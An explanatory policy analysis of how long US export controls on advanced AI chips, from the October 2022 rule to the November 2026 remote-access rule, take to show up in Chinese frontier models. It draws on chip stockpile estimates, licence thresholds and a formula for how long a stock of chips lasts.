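# How long US chip export rules take to show in Chinese frontier AI models

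## What the rules restrict and what the lag argument says

Since October 2022 the United States has required a government licence to sell advanced artificial intelligence (AI) chips to China. The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), the Commerce Department agency that writes and enforces the export rules, has since tightened the requirement several times and loosened it in some respects. Meanwhile, Chinese companies have kept releasing models close to the frontier, the highest capability available at the time. TIME, citing the research organisation Epoch AI, puts Chinese language models seven months behind American ones on average. Defenders of the rules argue that the effect on models is delayed because Chinese firms still train on chips they bought earlier. Whether this lag argument holds depends on how long the delay should be.

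### AI chips, training and serving

An AI chip is a computer chip specialised for the arithmetic of AI models. *How AI Chips Are Made*, from the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy (IAPS), names Nvidia's graphics processing units (GPUs) and Google's Tensor Processing Units as the two best-known types. Such chips do many identical calculations at once, at low numerical precision, and move data in and out of memory quickly, but they are poor at most other work. In 2020, *AI Chips*, from CSET, a Georgetown University research centre, estimated that running an AI application on older or general-purpose chips could cost tens to thousands of times more.

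The rules raise the cost of computing, but enough weaker chips can do the same arithmetic if the owner will pay for the electricity and accept the extra time. *Where the Chips Fall*, a review of the 2022–2024 rules by CSIS, a Washington think tank, lists this workaround among the things the first rule underestimated.

Developers need large numbers of chips both to train models and to serve them. Training builds a model by running an enormous body of data through the chips, which adjust the model's internal numbers as they go. A job that fills 2,000 chips for a month would take one chip more than 160 years, so developers split it across a cluster, a group of thousands of chips joined by fast links. Serving, also called inference or deployment, means running the finished model for its users, and every answer uses some computing power. Developers also use a great deal of computing power on experiments,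 most of which never lead to a product.

Compute here means the computing power available for research, including training, and for serving models to users. Because fleets mix many chip types, analysts measure them in H100-equivalents, the number of Nvidia H100s (a leading chip of 2022 and 2023) that would provide the same computing power. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users Explorer* estimates that OpenAI had 103,000 H100-equivalents in 2023, 386,000 in 2024 and 1.7 million in 2025. According to reported figures, OpenAI used more of its compute for research than for serving in 2024 and split it about evenly in 2025.

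A single training run can use a small fraction of such a fleet. The Chinese company DeepSeek said it trained its V3 model, released in December 2024, on 2,048 Nvidia H800s, a chip that performed much like the H100 for this purpose. That is about 0.5 per cent of OpenAI's estimated fleet in 2024. The University of Virginia's *Deeper Questions Raised by DeepSeek* could not confirm the number of chips but calculated that DeepSeek's methods would give the reported efficiency on that hardware. DeepSeek's figure excludes the experiments before the final run, so it understates what a firm needs to develop such a model.

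### What an export licence requirement does

The Bureau of Industry and Security's (BIS) *Implementation of Additional Export Controls* (2022) introduced a licence requirement for AI chips above certain performance limits. Sellers must apply to BIS before exporting these chips to China. The requirement also covers re-exports from third countries, transfers between parties inside China, and some chips that foreign factories make with American technology. BIS reviews most applications under a "presumption of denial", which means it normally refuses them.

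The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) can change how it reviews licence applications while still requiring a licence. In January 2026, its *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026) moved Nvidia's H200 and comparable or weaker chips from a presumption of denial to case-by-case review, on certain conditions. A seller still needs a licence for these chips, but now has some prospect of getting one.

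The licence requirement applies to sellers only from its effective date, which can fall well after BIS announces a rule or the press reports a draft. It does not affect chips that Chinese firms already own. It also covers only chips above its performance limits, so a chipmaker can design a product to fall just below them. Nvidia did this with the H800, which BIS brought under control in its October 2023 revision.

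The rules restrict finished chips, the machines that make them, and high-bandwidth memory, a fast type of memory that AI chips depend on. The restrictions on machines and memory affect Chinese factories, and they act more slowly than the restrictions on finished chips. However, the Congressional Research Service's *U.S. Export Controls and China* (2025) listed advanced chips sold under licence, third-party computing and open-source technology among the things China could still obtain.

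Third-party computing here means remote access, or renting the use of chips in someone else's data centre, often in a third country. According to WilmerHale's *US Government Restricts Remote Access To Advanced AI Chips* (2026), BIS had earlier advised that selling computing capacity fell outside the rules because the provider ships nothing to the customer. A rule of 19 November 2026 changed this for large volumes, and according to Jones Day's *United States Imposes License Requirements On Remote Access To Significant Computing Power* (2026), existing providers have 90 days to obtain a licence. Chinese developers could therefore often rent chips they could not buy during the first four years of the controls.

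### The argument of January 2025

The lag argument took its familiar form in the week after DeepSeek released R1, a model that works through a problem in steps before it answers. R1 performed close to OpenAI's comparable model at a small fraction of the price, and American technology shares fell. Many commentators concluded that the export controls had failed. Brookings' *DeepSeek Shows the Limits of US Export Controls on AI Chips* went further, arguing that the controls might be speeding up Chinese progress because engineers short of chips had to find more efficient methods.

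Lennart Heim, who led research on compute at the policy institute RAND, and Sihao Huang, who had written on Chinese AI governance, replied at the end of that month. Hardware controls, they wrote, "operate with a time lag". China was still running data centres with tens of thousands of chips that it had built before the restrictions, while US companies were building data centres for hundreds of thousands. They argued that the controls would be tested when the Chinese data centres needed upgrading or expansion. If the next generation of models needed 100,000 chips to train, the controls would severely hinder Chinese frontier development. If not, Chinese firms would still face more limited service to users, slower growth and less compute for generating training data.

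The lag argument combines two claims about timing. First, Heim and Huang held that real restrictions on AI chips began only in October 2023, because the H800 had made the 2022 rule nearly harmless to a buyer like DeepSeek. By that count, the controls were fifteen months old when R1 appeared, rather than the twenty-seven months critics could count from the 2022 rule. Second, even a watertight rule takes time to have an effect, because companies already have stocks of chips and data centers take time to build. A person can accept the first claim and doubt the second, but if both are right, the delays add up.

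Others made the same argument less precisely. RUSI, a London defence institute, said in *What Would a ‘Sputnik Moment’ for US–China AI Competition Look Like?* that the controls "may not have had time" to affect Chinese companies fully. The Foundation for American Innovation's *DeepSeek's Success Reinforces the Case for Export Controls* said that controls "require patience". In RAND's *DeepSeek's Lesson* (2025), Ashley Lin and Heim attributed the delay to controls imposing "cumulative constraints rather than creating absolute barriers". None of them gave a date. CSIS, looking back, says that officials designed the rules to degrade Chinese capabilities over time, but the aims BIS published in October 2022 had no timetable.

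Lin and Heim also answered the Brookings point. They argued that efficiency improves everywhere and that American firms work at it too. Scarcity may sharpen the incentive, but it also cuts the number of experiments a firm can run, and if it bred better research, small start-ups would lead the field. This last argument is weaker than it looks, since start-ups lack much besides chips. In early 2025 both sides accepted that Chinese models were close behind American ones. They disagreed about what would happen in the following years, and evidence on that is now starting to appear.

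Heim and Huang also acknowledged that their reasoning assumed controls that work perfectly, while the actual controls had loopholes and there were credible reports of large-scale smuggling. The effect could therefore be missing for at least two reasons even if compute is still valuable. Either the old stock of chips has not yet run short, or new chips keep arriving. In the first case the effect will eventually appear, and in the second it may never.

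### From a rule to a weaker model

The argument supposes a sequence of events, each of which takes time:

1. The rule takes effect, and sellers need a licence for new shipments.
2. New supply falls, to the extent that BIS refuses licences and buyers fail to find substitutes such as weaker legal chips, Chinese-made chips, smuggled chips or rented ones.
3. The old stock is outgrown. The chips still work, but the training run their owner wants next needs more of them. The time until this happens is the stock life.
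4. Clusters fall behind. US firms build larger ones with newer chips, and Chinese firms cannot match the size.
5. Training runs fall behind, in size and in number, and so does the experimenting that precedes them.
6. Released models fall behind, once the firms have finished, tested and published the models that came out of those runs.

Anyone can test a released model, but outsiders can follow the earlier steps only through trade data, company statements and estimates of who owns which chips. So public debate tends to judge the rules by model releases, which are the last step.

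The third step is the least intuitive, since nothing happens to the chips themselves. On Epoch AI's estimates, a firm that matched OpenAI's fleet in 2023 and then bought nothing would have had a fleet about a seventeenth the size of OpenAI's by 2025. It could still have trained models of the 2023 size, so whether it felt the shortage would depend on its plans.

The delays at each step in the sequence can't simply be added together. A company can plan its next model while its data centre is being built, and a stockpile gathered before a rule takes effect can hide a fall in supply for a year or more. A rule may also cut supply sharply but leave the capability of released models unchanged, if developers find a way to do as much with fewer chips.

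### Two gaps that move at different speeds

The compute gap is the ratio of US firms' available compute to that of Chinese firms. The capability gap is how many months earlier an American model reached the level of today's best Chinese model. Divergence is a lasting widening of the capability gap, which should occur if the lag argument is correct.

By the end of 2025, American companies had far more AI compute than China. Epoch AI calculates that five of them (Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle) held 71 per cent of the AI compute in its worldwide data, up from 63 per cent in early 2024. Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI* gives a median estimate of 660,000 H100-equivalents smuggled into China through 2025, with a range of 290,000 to 1.6 million, and puts the median at roughly a third of the country's total. That implies a total of about 2 million, not far above the 1.7 million estimated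 for OpenAI alone, though the wide range makes this comparison rough.

People inside Chinese laboratories describe the same shortage. DeepSeek's founder, Liang Wenfeng, said his company's problem was never money but "the embargo on high-end chips". At a summit at Tsinghua University, researchers from Alibaba, Tencent and several start-ups put the chance of a Chinese company overtaking the American leaders within three to five years below 20 per cent, according to eWeek's *China’s AI Industry Confronts Compute Gap With US*, which cites the South China Morning Post.

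Yet a compute gap can widen for a long time before the capability gap does, partly because a firm short of chips can protect its next model by giving its users less compute. Heim and Huang put the share of compute that AI companies use for deployment at 60 to 80 per cent. Epoch AI's figure for OpenAI in 2025 is closer to half, but either share leaves a firm plenty of compute to move into training. The shortage then appears first as slow service, usage limits or a smaller customer base. Heim and Huang expected this, writing that controls affect a whole ecosystem more easily than an individual training run.

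Better methods also let a firm do more with a fixed stock of chips. Lin and Heim report that over twelve years algorithmic advances halved the compute needed for a given performance roughly every eight months. On that trend, a firm whose stock was frozen could after two years do work that once took eight times as many chips. Heim and Huang call this the access effect. They call it the performance effect when a firm with more chips uses the same methods to build a stronger model. A follower's models therefore keep improving while the leader pulls further ahead, and a reader of benchmark headlines may notice only the improvement. Distillation, the training of one model on the outputs of a stronger one, helps the follower further because the leader has already done much of the work.

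Heim and Huang point out that American companies keep some of their best systems private, so a comparison of released models could show a steady gap while the real gap grew.

In RAND's *China's AI Models Are Closing the Gap* (2025), Heim predicted that China would probably match US model capabilities that year, and said that America's real advantage lay in its total compute and what that compute could do for the economy. This is a coherent defence of the controls, but it differs from the claim that Chinese models will fall behind, and it could hold even if they never did. Evidence that the compute gap has widened supports the early part of the lag argument, up to the size of clusters, but cannot by itself establish that weaker models follow.

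Heim and Huang argued in January 2025 that the rules' effect would show when Chinese data centres needed upgrading or expansion, but they gave no date. They did not estimate how long each step takes between a rule's effective date and the release of a model it has weakened, or say when the absence of weaker models should count against their argument. By December 2026, more than four years had passed since the first rule and about three since the revision they took as the real start.

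## The date from which each rule limited supply

Heim and Huang dated the real start of the controls to October 2023, while critics counted from October 2022. Each rule can also have several dates, because BIS announces it, publishes it in the Federal Register (the US government's official journal) and sets an effective date, sometimes with a later deadline for sellers to comply. BIS can also impose a licence requirement on a single company immediately by letter. A rule starts to limit supply on the day sellers have to stop shipping, and how tight the limit is depends on the best chip they can still sell.

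### October 2022: the A100 and H100

BIS released its first rule on 7 October 2022 and published it six days later (BIS, 2022). The rule had two parts, one on advanced chips and supercomputers and one on chip manufacturing. The chip controls took effect on 21 October, but Nvidia's limit had started eight weeks earlier. The company told investors that on 26 August the government had ordered it, effective immediately, to get a licence before shipping the A100 or H100 to China. The A100 was then its leading training chip, and the H100 was the successor it was about to sell.

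The rule covered a chip only if it met two tests. Its processing performance had to be at least 4,800, calculated as trillions of operations per second multiplied by the length in bits of the numbers used. It also had to exchange data with other chips at 600 gigabytes per second or more. The A100 just met both tests and the H100 passed them easily, but Nvidia could take a chip outside the rule by lowering either figure. It cut the data exchange rate to 400 gigabytes per second, left arithmetic speed almost unchanged, and sold the resulting chips in China as the A800 and H800.

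Link speed matters when thousands of chips train one model together, but engineers can make up for some of the lost speed with software. CSIS faults BIS for relying so heavily on link speed, since manufacturers could also understate it or sell chips whose speed the buyer could change afterwards. BIS itself said the chips Nvidia was still selling offered "nearly comparable AI model training capability", according to a CSIS report that The Republic of Agora (2025) republished. Chinese firms could therefore lawfully buy chips close to the best American ones for about a year.

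The other part of the rule aimed to keep Chinese factories from making advanced logic chips, with a threshold at the 14- and 16-nanometre generations. CSIS notes that in September 2023 Huawei released a phone with a 7-nanometre processor, well past that threshold, made by the Chinese manufacturer SMIC. These controls on chipmaking machines date from the same month as the chip controls, but they limit what Chinese factories can build later, so one can infer little from their date about how many Nvidia chips a Chinese laboratory could buy in 2023.

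### October 2023: the H800

The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) announced its revision on 17 October 2023 and published the text on 25 October. The general effective date was 17 November. Nvidia again had less time than other sellers. It disclosed that on 23 October the government had made the licence requirement effective immediately for the company's main data-centre chips, including the A800 and H800.

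The revision dropped link speed as a test, as Access Partnership's *Access Alert* reported at the time. It kept total processing performance (TPP), BIS's measure of how fast a chip does arithmetic, calculated much as in 2022. Mondaq gives the main threshold as a TPP of 4,800, or 1,600 for a chip that also meets a minimum performance density (TPP divided by the chip's area). The density condition stops a manufacturer from selling several small, fast chips in place of one large one. The H800 had a TPP of almost 16,000, more than three times the main threshold.

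Nvidia's next product for China was the H20, with a TPP of about 2,370, or 15 per cent of the H100's. A buyer needed nearly seven H20s to match the computing power of one H100. The H20 kept very fast memory, which made it more useful for serving models than for training them. After October 2023 the best lawful chip was much weaker for training than the best restricted chip, whereas after October 2022 it had been nearly as good.

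The same revision closed a route through foreign subsidiaries. It required a licence to send advanced chips to any company with its headquarters, or its ultimate parent's headquarters, in China, wherever the company is located. BIS's *Guidance Regarding Enforcement of License Requirements for Advanced Computing Items* (2026) dates this requirement to 17 November 2023. The requirement also covers Macau and the other countries under a US arms embargo (Country Group D:5 in the regulations).

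### High-bandwidth memory and a rule that never applied

BIS released the next large package on 2 December 2024 and published *Foreign-Produced Direct Product Rule Additions, and Refinements to Controls for Advanced Computing* (2024) in the Federal Register three days later. The abstract lists new controls on high-bandwidth memory, chip-making equipment and certain foreign products. The memory controls applied above a bandwidth of two gigabytes per second per square millimetre, which covered every type of high-bandwidth memory then in production. Sellers had until 31 December to comply. BIS also added 140 companies and other bodies to its Entity List, according to CSIS's *Understanding the Biden Administration’s Updated Export Controls*. Exporters need a licence to ship controlled goods to anyone on that list.

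This rule limited the memory that Chinese chip designers such as Huawei could buy to use with their own processors. It did not cover memory already built into a finished AI chip that fell below the chip thresholds, so Nvidia could keep selling the H20.

In January 2025 BIS published the AI Diffusion Rule, a worldwide licensing system that sorted countries into tiers. The rule took effect on publication, but BIS gave sellers 120 days, until mid-May, to comply with most of it. In May BIS announced that it would not enforce the rule. The text stayed in the regulations until November 2026, but its new requirements never restricted any sales, so its effective date is not a useful starting point for measuring how long export rules take to affect Chinese models.

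The Diffusion Rule had moved the 2023 headquarters requirement for the strongest chips into a different section of the regulations. After BIS stopped enforcing the rule, exporters asked whether that requirement still applied, and BIS did not confirm that it did until 31 May 2026. Crowell & Moring's *BIS Confirms Advanced Chip License Requirements Extend to D:5 and Macau-Headquartered Entities* (2026) describes the confirmation as closing an ambiguity. For about a year, a seller to the foreign subsidiary of a Chinese firm had some reason to doubt that it needed a licence.

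### April 2025 to January 2026: the H20 and H200

The US government restricted the H20 by letter, without first publishing a rule. Nvidia disclosed in April 2025 that the government had told it on 9 April to obtain a licence to export the H20 and any chip that matched its memory or link speeds. In July the company said the government had assured it that it would grant licences, and BIS began doing so in August. The near-total stop in supply therefore lasted about four months, though the licence requirement remained. Chinese officials then discouraged companies from buying the chip.

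On 8 December 2025 President Trump announced that Nvidia could sell the H200 to approved customers in China. BIS implemented this through a rule allowing case-by-case review, which took effect on 15 January 2026. According to Compute Law Blog, the easier review covers only chips with a TPP below 21,000 and a memory bandwidth below 6,500 gigabytes per second that are exported directly from the United States. The H200, now the best chip a Chinese firm might be able to buy, has the same TPP as the H100 and nearly seven times that of the H20.

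Under the rule in the Federal Register (2026), a seller's total shipments of a product to China and Macau may not exceed half of what it has shipped to customers in the United States. The seller must also show that sales to China do not divert factory capacity from American buyers, and the recipient must screen its own customers to prevent unauthorised remote access. The cap on H200 shipments to China therefore rises only as long as American customers keep buying the H200, which newer chips have overtaken.

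The Institute for Security and Technology's *A Changing Export Control Landscape* warned that the policy would give China high-end chips it would not otherwise have. But Beijing in effect blocked the purchases. Press reports in January 2026 described customs officials refusing the H200 entry and the government telling technology companies to buy it only where necessary. China's shortage of H200s since then was therefore partly the result of Chinese policy, and counting from the date of a US rule would attribute the whole shortage to Washington.

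### The rule of 19 November 2026

BIS (2026) announced its rule on remote access on 15 November 2026, to stop firms from getting round the existing restrictions through data centres in third countries. BIS said the Treasury Department and the National Security Council had directed and written the rule, which WilmerHale reads as a sign of disagreement within the government over whether to issue it. Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) confirms that the text went on public display on 16 November and that the rule was published and took effect on 19 November. It is an interim final rule, so it is binding while BIS takes comments, which are due by 19 January 2027.

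Law firms agree on the main provision, a new section of the regulations (744.24) described in the National Law Review (2026). It requires a licence to send advanced chips, or servers containing them, to a data centre if the sender knows that the centre gives or will give Chinese-headquartered companies access to more than 12,000,000 aggregate TPP. Aggregate TPP is the sum of the TPP of all the chips those companies can use, at one site or across linked sites that share work. The provision covers data centres anywhere abroad and also applies to customers from Macau and the other D:5 countries.

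A second article in the National Law Review (2026) converts the threshold into numbers of chips. An H100 or H200 has a TPP of 15,832, so 758 of them exceed the threshold, as do 223 of Nvidia's newer B300s or five racks of its GB200 system. The Diffusion Rule would have let a customer receive 26,900,000 TPP a year without a licence, more than twice the threshold.

The 2,048 H800s DeepSeek used for V3 total about 32 million TPP, so the threshold is a little over a third of that cluster. A developer renting just under the limit would need about 2.7 times as long for the same training run, if nothing else changed. The limit counts all the covered customers of a data centre together, so two Chinese firms renting 400 H100s each from the same operator would exceed it. One firm could apparently rent 700 from each of several unconnected operators. That would provide computing power for experiments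 and for serving users, but not for a single large training run, which needs fast links between all its chips.

Sellers have to find out who the data centre's customers are and who owns them. If the operator does not provide this information, BIS presumes that the seller knew of the prohibited use. Holland & Knight's *Controls In The Cloud* (2026) says the rule also covers a data centre whose customer is not Chinese but trains models for a Chinese company.

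The rule also covers chips already abroad. If an operator starts to use them for Chinese customers above the threshold, BIS treats the change of use as a new transfer that needs a licence. Shipments already in transit could proceed under the old terms if they arrived within 30 days. Existing operators have 90 days, until 17 February 2027, to get a licence, so a Chinese developer with a large rented cluster in Malaysia could have used it throughout December 2026. Morrison Foerster reports that operators who continue without a licence "face future export restrictions".

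Several kinds of access remain. BIS reviews applications case by case, with no presumption of denial, so even a large provider may get a licence. The second National Law Review article explains that the rule does not cover data centres in the United States because nobody has exported the chips in them. Operators may also serve Chinese companies above the threshold if the chips run only commercial recommender systems, which rank or suggest products and content, and the exporter reports the arrangement to BIS. According to WilmerHale, this exception excludes any system that generates new content, so it does not help developers of language models.

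The rule also requires a licence to send advanced chips to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil, where the government considers diversion likely. Holland & Knight adds the United Arab Emirates, with an exception for preapproved parties, while the other firms list only the five. Recipients in the five countries with American headquarters or parent companies are exempt if the supplier files monthly reports, but WilmerHale finds no exception for American operators under the data-centre provision.

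A third set of changes concerns chips that Chinese firms design themselves and order from foreign factories. BIS already presumed that advanced processors were controlled data-centre chips unless the factory could show otherwise. The November rule removes some of the ways a factory can do this if the designer or its parent is in China, certain other countries of concern, or one of the five newly restricted countries.

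### Whether renting was already covered

BIS says that its 2023 rule, which required a licence for chips "for an entity" headquartered in China, already covered the largest rentals. In the preamble to the November rule, which Holland & Knight quotes, BIS says the phrase always included chips sent to a third country when a Chinese company was the buyer or the main remote user, defined as using more than half of the data centre's total computing power. It advises companies that broke this requirement to report themselves. On this reading, many large rentals became unlawful on 17 November 2023, three years before most providers were told.

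The agency's earlier statements count against it, including the advice on computing capacity that WilmerHale cited. In January 2026, Crowell & Moring's *House Passes Remote Access Security Act to Limit Adversaries' Remote Access* (2026) still reported that BIS did not consider cloud services to be exports. The bill, which the House passed by 369 votes to 22 on 12 January, would give BIS authority over remote access. Latham & Watkins' *What the Remote Access Security Act Means for Export Controls Compliance Programs* linked its passage to what many saw as a gap in the agency's powers. WilmerHale adds that BIS had supported the bill, apparently because it thought it needed a change in the law. The bill had not become law when the November rule appeared.

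BIS could answer that the bill deals with remote access in general, while the agency's reading of the 2023 rule covers only data centres that mainly serve a Chinese company. If someone fills a building with chips for one Chinese tenant, the chips are at least arguably for that tenant, even if the law has a gap for ordinary cloud services. But the 2023 text did not mention rented computing, and the second National Law Review article describes an industry that built data centres in South-East Asia on the understanding that renting was lawful. Morrison Foerster calls the agency's claims about past data centres "contestable".

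Requiring a licence to ship a chip to a particular kind of user is a familiar use of export law, so the new rule's demands on sellers look easier to defend. WilmerHale is more doubtful about the demands on operators that already hold the chips. It notes that the rule does not identify which prohibition the 90-day licences would lift, and finds it unclear whether BIS can impose every part of the rule without new legislation. A successful challenge to the demands on operators could leave existing rentals in place while the licence requirement for sellers still stopped new hardware from reaching the same data centres.

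The supply of computing power depended more on what sellers did than on whether the 2023 text already prohibited renting it. Before the November rule, the Institute for Security and Technology described cloud access as a path of least resistance for restricted companies, so any existing prohibition had not stopped renting. Even the guidance of May 2026 allowed legitimate operators to keep running and servicing the chips they had.

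### What each starting date measures

By December 2026, the first rule was four years old, the revision was three, and the rule on renting was a few weeks old. Each limited supply in a different way.

For chips that a Chinese company could buy, the evidence favours Heim and Huang's date. The quality of lawful training chips first fell sharply on 23 October 2023, when Nvidia had to stop selling the H800. The 2022 rule may still have raised costs and made Chinese firms less willing to rely on American suppliers, so its effect in the first year should not be counted as zero.

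The limit on foreign memory for chips designed in China dates from 31 December 2024. The practical limit on rented chips began on 19 November 2026 for new hardware and begins in February 2027 for existing providers. A claim about Chinese developers' total computing power has to weight these dates by how much each route supplied, because a ban on buying chips has less effect while developers can still rent them.

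| Rule or order | Effective date | What it removed | What remained lawful |
|---|---|---|---|
| First chip rule | 21 October 2022 (26 August for Nvidia) | A100 and H100 | A800 and H800, close to the H100 for training; renting |
| Revision of the chip rule | 17 November 2023 (23 October for Nvidia's main data-centre chips) | A800 and H800; sales to Chinese firms' foreign subsidiaries | H20, with 15 per cent of the H100's processing performance; renting, though BIS now disputes this for data centres with a Chinese main user |
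| Memory rule | 2 December 2024, with compliance by 31 December | High-bandwidth memory sold separately | H20 with its memory built in; renting |
| AI Diffusion Rule | January 2025, with compliance due in May | Nothing, since BIS did not enforce its new requirements | H20 until April 2025; renting |
| Licence requirement for the H20 | 9 April 2025 | H20, until BIS began granting licences in August | Weaker chips; renting |
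| Easier review for the H200 | 15 January 2026 | Nothing; it loosened the controls | H200 under licence, though Beijing in effect blocked purchases; renting |
| Remote-access rule | 19 November 2026, with 90 days for existing providers to obtain a licence | Unlicensed supply of chips to foreign data centres that give Chinese firms more than 12,000,000 aggregate TPP | Renting below the threshold, under licence or in the United States; H200 under licence |

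## Chips bought before each rule and how long they last

The length of the lag depends on how many chips each Chinese firm bought before sales stopped and how quickly the models it wanted to train outgrew them.

### Purchases before the first two rules

*How Much Compute Does China Have?*, from ChinaTalk, a newsletter on Chinese technology, has the fullest public count of legal purchases. It uses estimates that Epoch AI derives from Nvidia's disclosures, including its revenue on the chips it made for China.

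| Rule that ended sales | Chip | Estimated number bought | H100-equivalents |
|---|---|---|---|
| October 2022 | A100 | 198,000 | 62,000 |
| October 2023 | A800 | 121,000 | 38,000 |
| October 2023 | H800 | 116,000 | 116,000 |
| April 2025 | H20 | 1,495,000 | 224,000 |

Including a small number of AMD chips, the total is a little over 460,000 H100-equivalents, with a 90 per cent range of 395,000 to 570,000. The A100 figure is the least certain, because Nvidia sold that chip worldwide and China's share is hard to separate. ChinaTalk converts chips by peak operations per second. China has thirteen times as many H20s as H800s, but by that measure the H20s have less than twice the total computing power.

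High-Flyer, the hedge fund that owns DeepSeek, had more than 10,000 A100s by mid-2022, according to Financial Times reporting cited in CSIS's *DeepSeek, Huawei, Export Controls, and the Future of the U.S.-China AI Race*. It had owned about 1,000 GPUs in 2019. Only four other Chinese companies, all large technology companies, had as many A100s at the time. High-Flyer's founder, Liang Wenfeng, said it bought the chips to run larger experiments, so expecting a ban apparently had little to do with the purchases. DeepSeek could use the chips from its founding in 2023.

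The large platforms, including the best known, Alibaba, Tencent, ByteDance and Baidu, did most of their buying the following year. Nvidia's disclosed sales to China between the end of October 2022 and the end of October 2023 exceeded $9 billion, though CSIS notes that this includes chips with little use in AI. No public figures show how the A800s and H800s were divided among the platforms. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Owners Explorer* (2026) groups all mainland Chinese buyers into a single category.

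American officials could have stopped Chinese firms from buying some of these chips. Former officials told CSIS that the government knew by December 2022 that sales of the A800 and H800 were defeating the policy, and RAND dates the discovery a month earlier. According to the Institute for Progress, the H800 was on sale for nearly seven months before the October 2023 revision. Chinese firms therefore bought all their legal H800s, including the ones DeepSeek used for V3, after the US government knew about the problem.

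The most quoted figure for DeepSeek's chips comes from SemiAnalysis, a semiconductor consultancy. Citing anonymous industry sources, it wrote in early 2025 that DeepSeek and High-Flyer had about 50,000 Nvidia Hopper chips, including at least 10,000 H100s, 10,000 H800s and 30,000 H20s. It counted 10,000 A100s separately. Nvidia could never legally sell the H100 in China, so DeepSeek would have a reason to hide any it owned, and outsiders cannot easily check the number. An H20 has 15 per cent of an H100's processing performance, so the 50,000 chips come to only about 24,500 H100-equivalents.

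### The H20 and the orders before April 2025

Nvidia reportedly shipped about a million H20s to China in 2024. Nikkei Asia's *ByteDance, Alibaba, and Tencent stockpile billions worth of Nvidia chips* reports that the three companies began preparing that year in case Washington blocked the H20 too. They asked Nvidia for about a million more, roughly a year's supply, ideally by the end of May 2025. One of Nikkei's sources valued the rush orders at more than $12 billion. The Institute for Progress, which was urging the government to block the shipments, put them at 1.3 million chips and $16 billion. The South China Morning Post also reported orders of at least $16 billion in the first quarter.

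Nvidia delivered only part of this before 9 April, when it began to need a licence. The deliveries were worth several billion dollars, according to Nikkei's source. ChinaTalk's total of about 1.5 million H20s bought by Chinese firms is consistent with that. If a million of them arrived in 2024, about half a million arrived in early 2025, and those would have cost about $6 billion at the price implied by Nikkei's figures.

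Some of these orders would have come without any threat of a ban. Demand for computing power jumped after DeepSeek released R1, and in February 2025 Tencent began building DeepSeek's model into WeChat. A firm that places a large order may be hoarding chips, or it may expect to use them all within months. Only chips beyond its current needs extend how long it can go without new ones.

### How warning enlarges a stock

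Buyers who learn of a rule before it takes effect have time and reason to stockpile. The clearest case is high-bandwidth memory. The press first reported the US plan to restrict it in July 2024, according to RAND, or in August, according to CSIS, and the rule took effect in December. Industry sources told CSIS that Huawei used the interval to gather enough memory for at least a year of planned production, mostly from Samsung and possibly through shell companies. CSIS criticizes the government for losing the advantage of surprise.

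Unlike a stock of AI chips, a factory's stock of memory is used up in production. A year's supply lasts a year at the planned rate of production, and longer if production falls short. By CSIS's figures, the December 2024 rule could not have limited Huawei's output of AI chips much before the end of 2025. The leak therefore added about a year to the lag on that route.

An immediate order by letter, like the one on the H20, prevents a rush to buy in the final weeks, but buyers can still anticipate a ban. A Chinese technology executive told Nikkei Asia that the industry had expected the H20 curb. By then, Washington had banned the A100 and then the chips Nvidia designed to replace it.

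Manufacturers' supply often limits how many chips buyers can stockpile. The Institute for Progress points out that Nvidia had more buyers than chips, and the three platforms did not get everything they ordered. Advance notice also matters less for rented computing, because developers cannot save unused hours for later. They can use the 90-day grace period in the November 2026 rule to finish a training run or bring one forward.

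### The stock-life formula

Three numbers are enough to estimate the stock life, the time until a firm outgrows its chips. Suppose a developer's last large run used N chips, and the compute of the runs it wants grows g-fold every year. After t years the run it wants needs N × g^t chips of the same kind. It outgrows a stock of S chips when that number reaches S, which gives

t = ln(S/N) / ln(g)

where ln is the natural logarithm.

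DeepSeek would outgrow its chip stock around December 2026 if it had 50,000 chips, the SemiAnalysis figure, and its training runs grew fivefold a year. That growth rate is Epoch AI's estimate for the compute used to train frontier language models since 2020. DeepSeek reported using 2,048 chips to train V3, released in December 2024, so the stock is about 25 times the size of that run, which fivefold annual growth would reach in about two years. If DeepSeek could free only half its chips for one run, the stock would last 1.6 years. With the whole stock free and threefold annual growth, it would last 2.9 years.

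Because the growth compounds, even a very large purchase adds little time. Doubling the stock adds about five months when g is 5 and under eight months when g is 3. If a single firm had owned every H800 that Nvidia legally sold to China and had last trained on 2,000 of them, its stock life would be only about two and a half years.

Venkat Somala is one of the few defenders of the rules who have put a number on the lag. In *Ban the H20*, a 2025 guest article in ChinaTalk, he wrote that export controls typically take one to two years to have their full effect, but he did not show how he arrived at this. Counted from October 2023, his estimate would put the full effect between late 2024 and late 2025. In the basic DeepSeek example, even the start of a shortage comes more than three years after the rule. Most of the difference comes from V3, which DeepSeek released fourteen months after the H800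 ban and trained on a small part of its reported chip stock.

### What changes the answer

The formula assumes that the owner wants ever larger runs, can put every chip into a single run, has only one type of chip, and adds no chips. Each assumption can fail, which lengthens the stock life in some cases and shortens it in others.

Epoch AI's 90 per cent interval for the yearly growth in training compute is four to six times, at which DeepSeek's chips would last between 1.8 and 2.3 years. *Trends in AI Supercomputers* (2025) gives a figure near the low end of that range, 4.1 times a year since 2010, for notable models of all kinds. Developers can also run the same chips for longer. Epoch AI finds that the training time of frontier language models has grown about 1.4 times a year, so the number of chips of a given type has to grow only about 3.6 times a year. At that rate, DeepSeek's chips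 would last 2.5 years. Training times cannot keep growing for long, because Epoch AI expects runs longer than about nine months to be uneconomic and thinks frontier developers will reach that limit around 2027.

How long a stock of chips lasts depends more on the size of run its owner wants than on any plausible error in the chip count, and the formula cannot determine that size. DeepSeek's V3 was a small run for its capability, whereas Meta used 16,384 H100s for Llama 3.1 in 2024. If DeepSeek had wanted a run of Meta's size at the end of 2024, and runs five times larger each year afterwards, its 50,000 chips would have lasted about eight months. A company aiming to match the largest American runs could have outgrown its chips before the lag argument appeared in January 2025, while one that kept to V3-sized runs would never outgrow them.

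DeepSeek's 50,000 chips would last 1.6 years rather than two if counted as H100-equivalents. The real figure may be lower because engineers cannot easily combine different chip types in one training run. If DeepSeek used only its 10,000 H800s, the stock would last one year.

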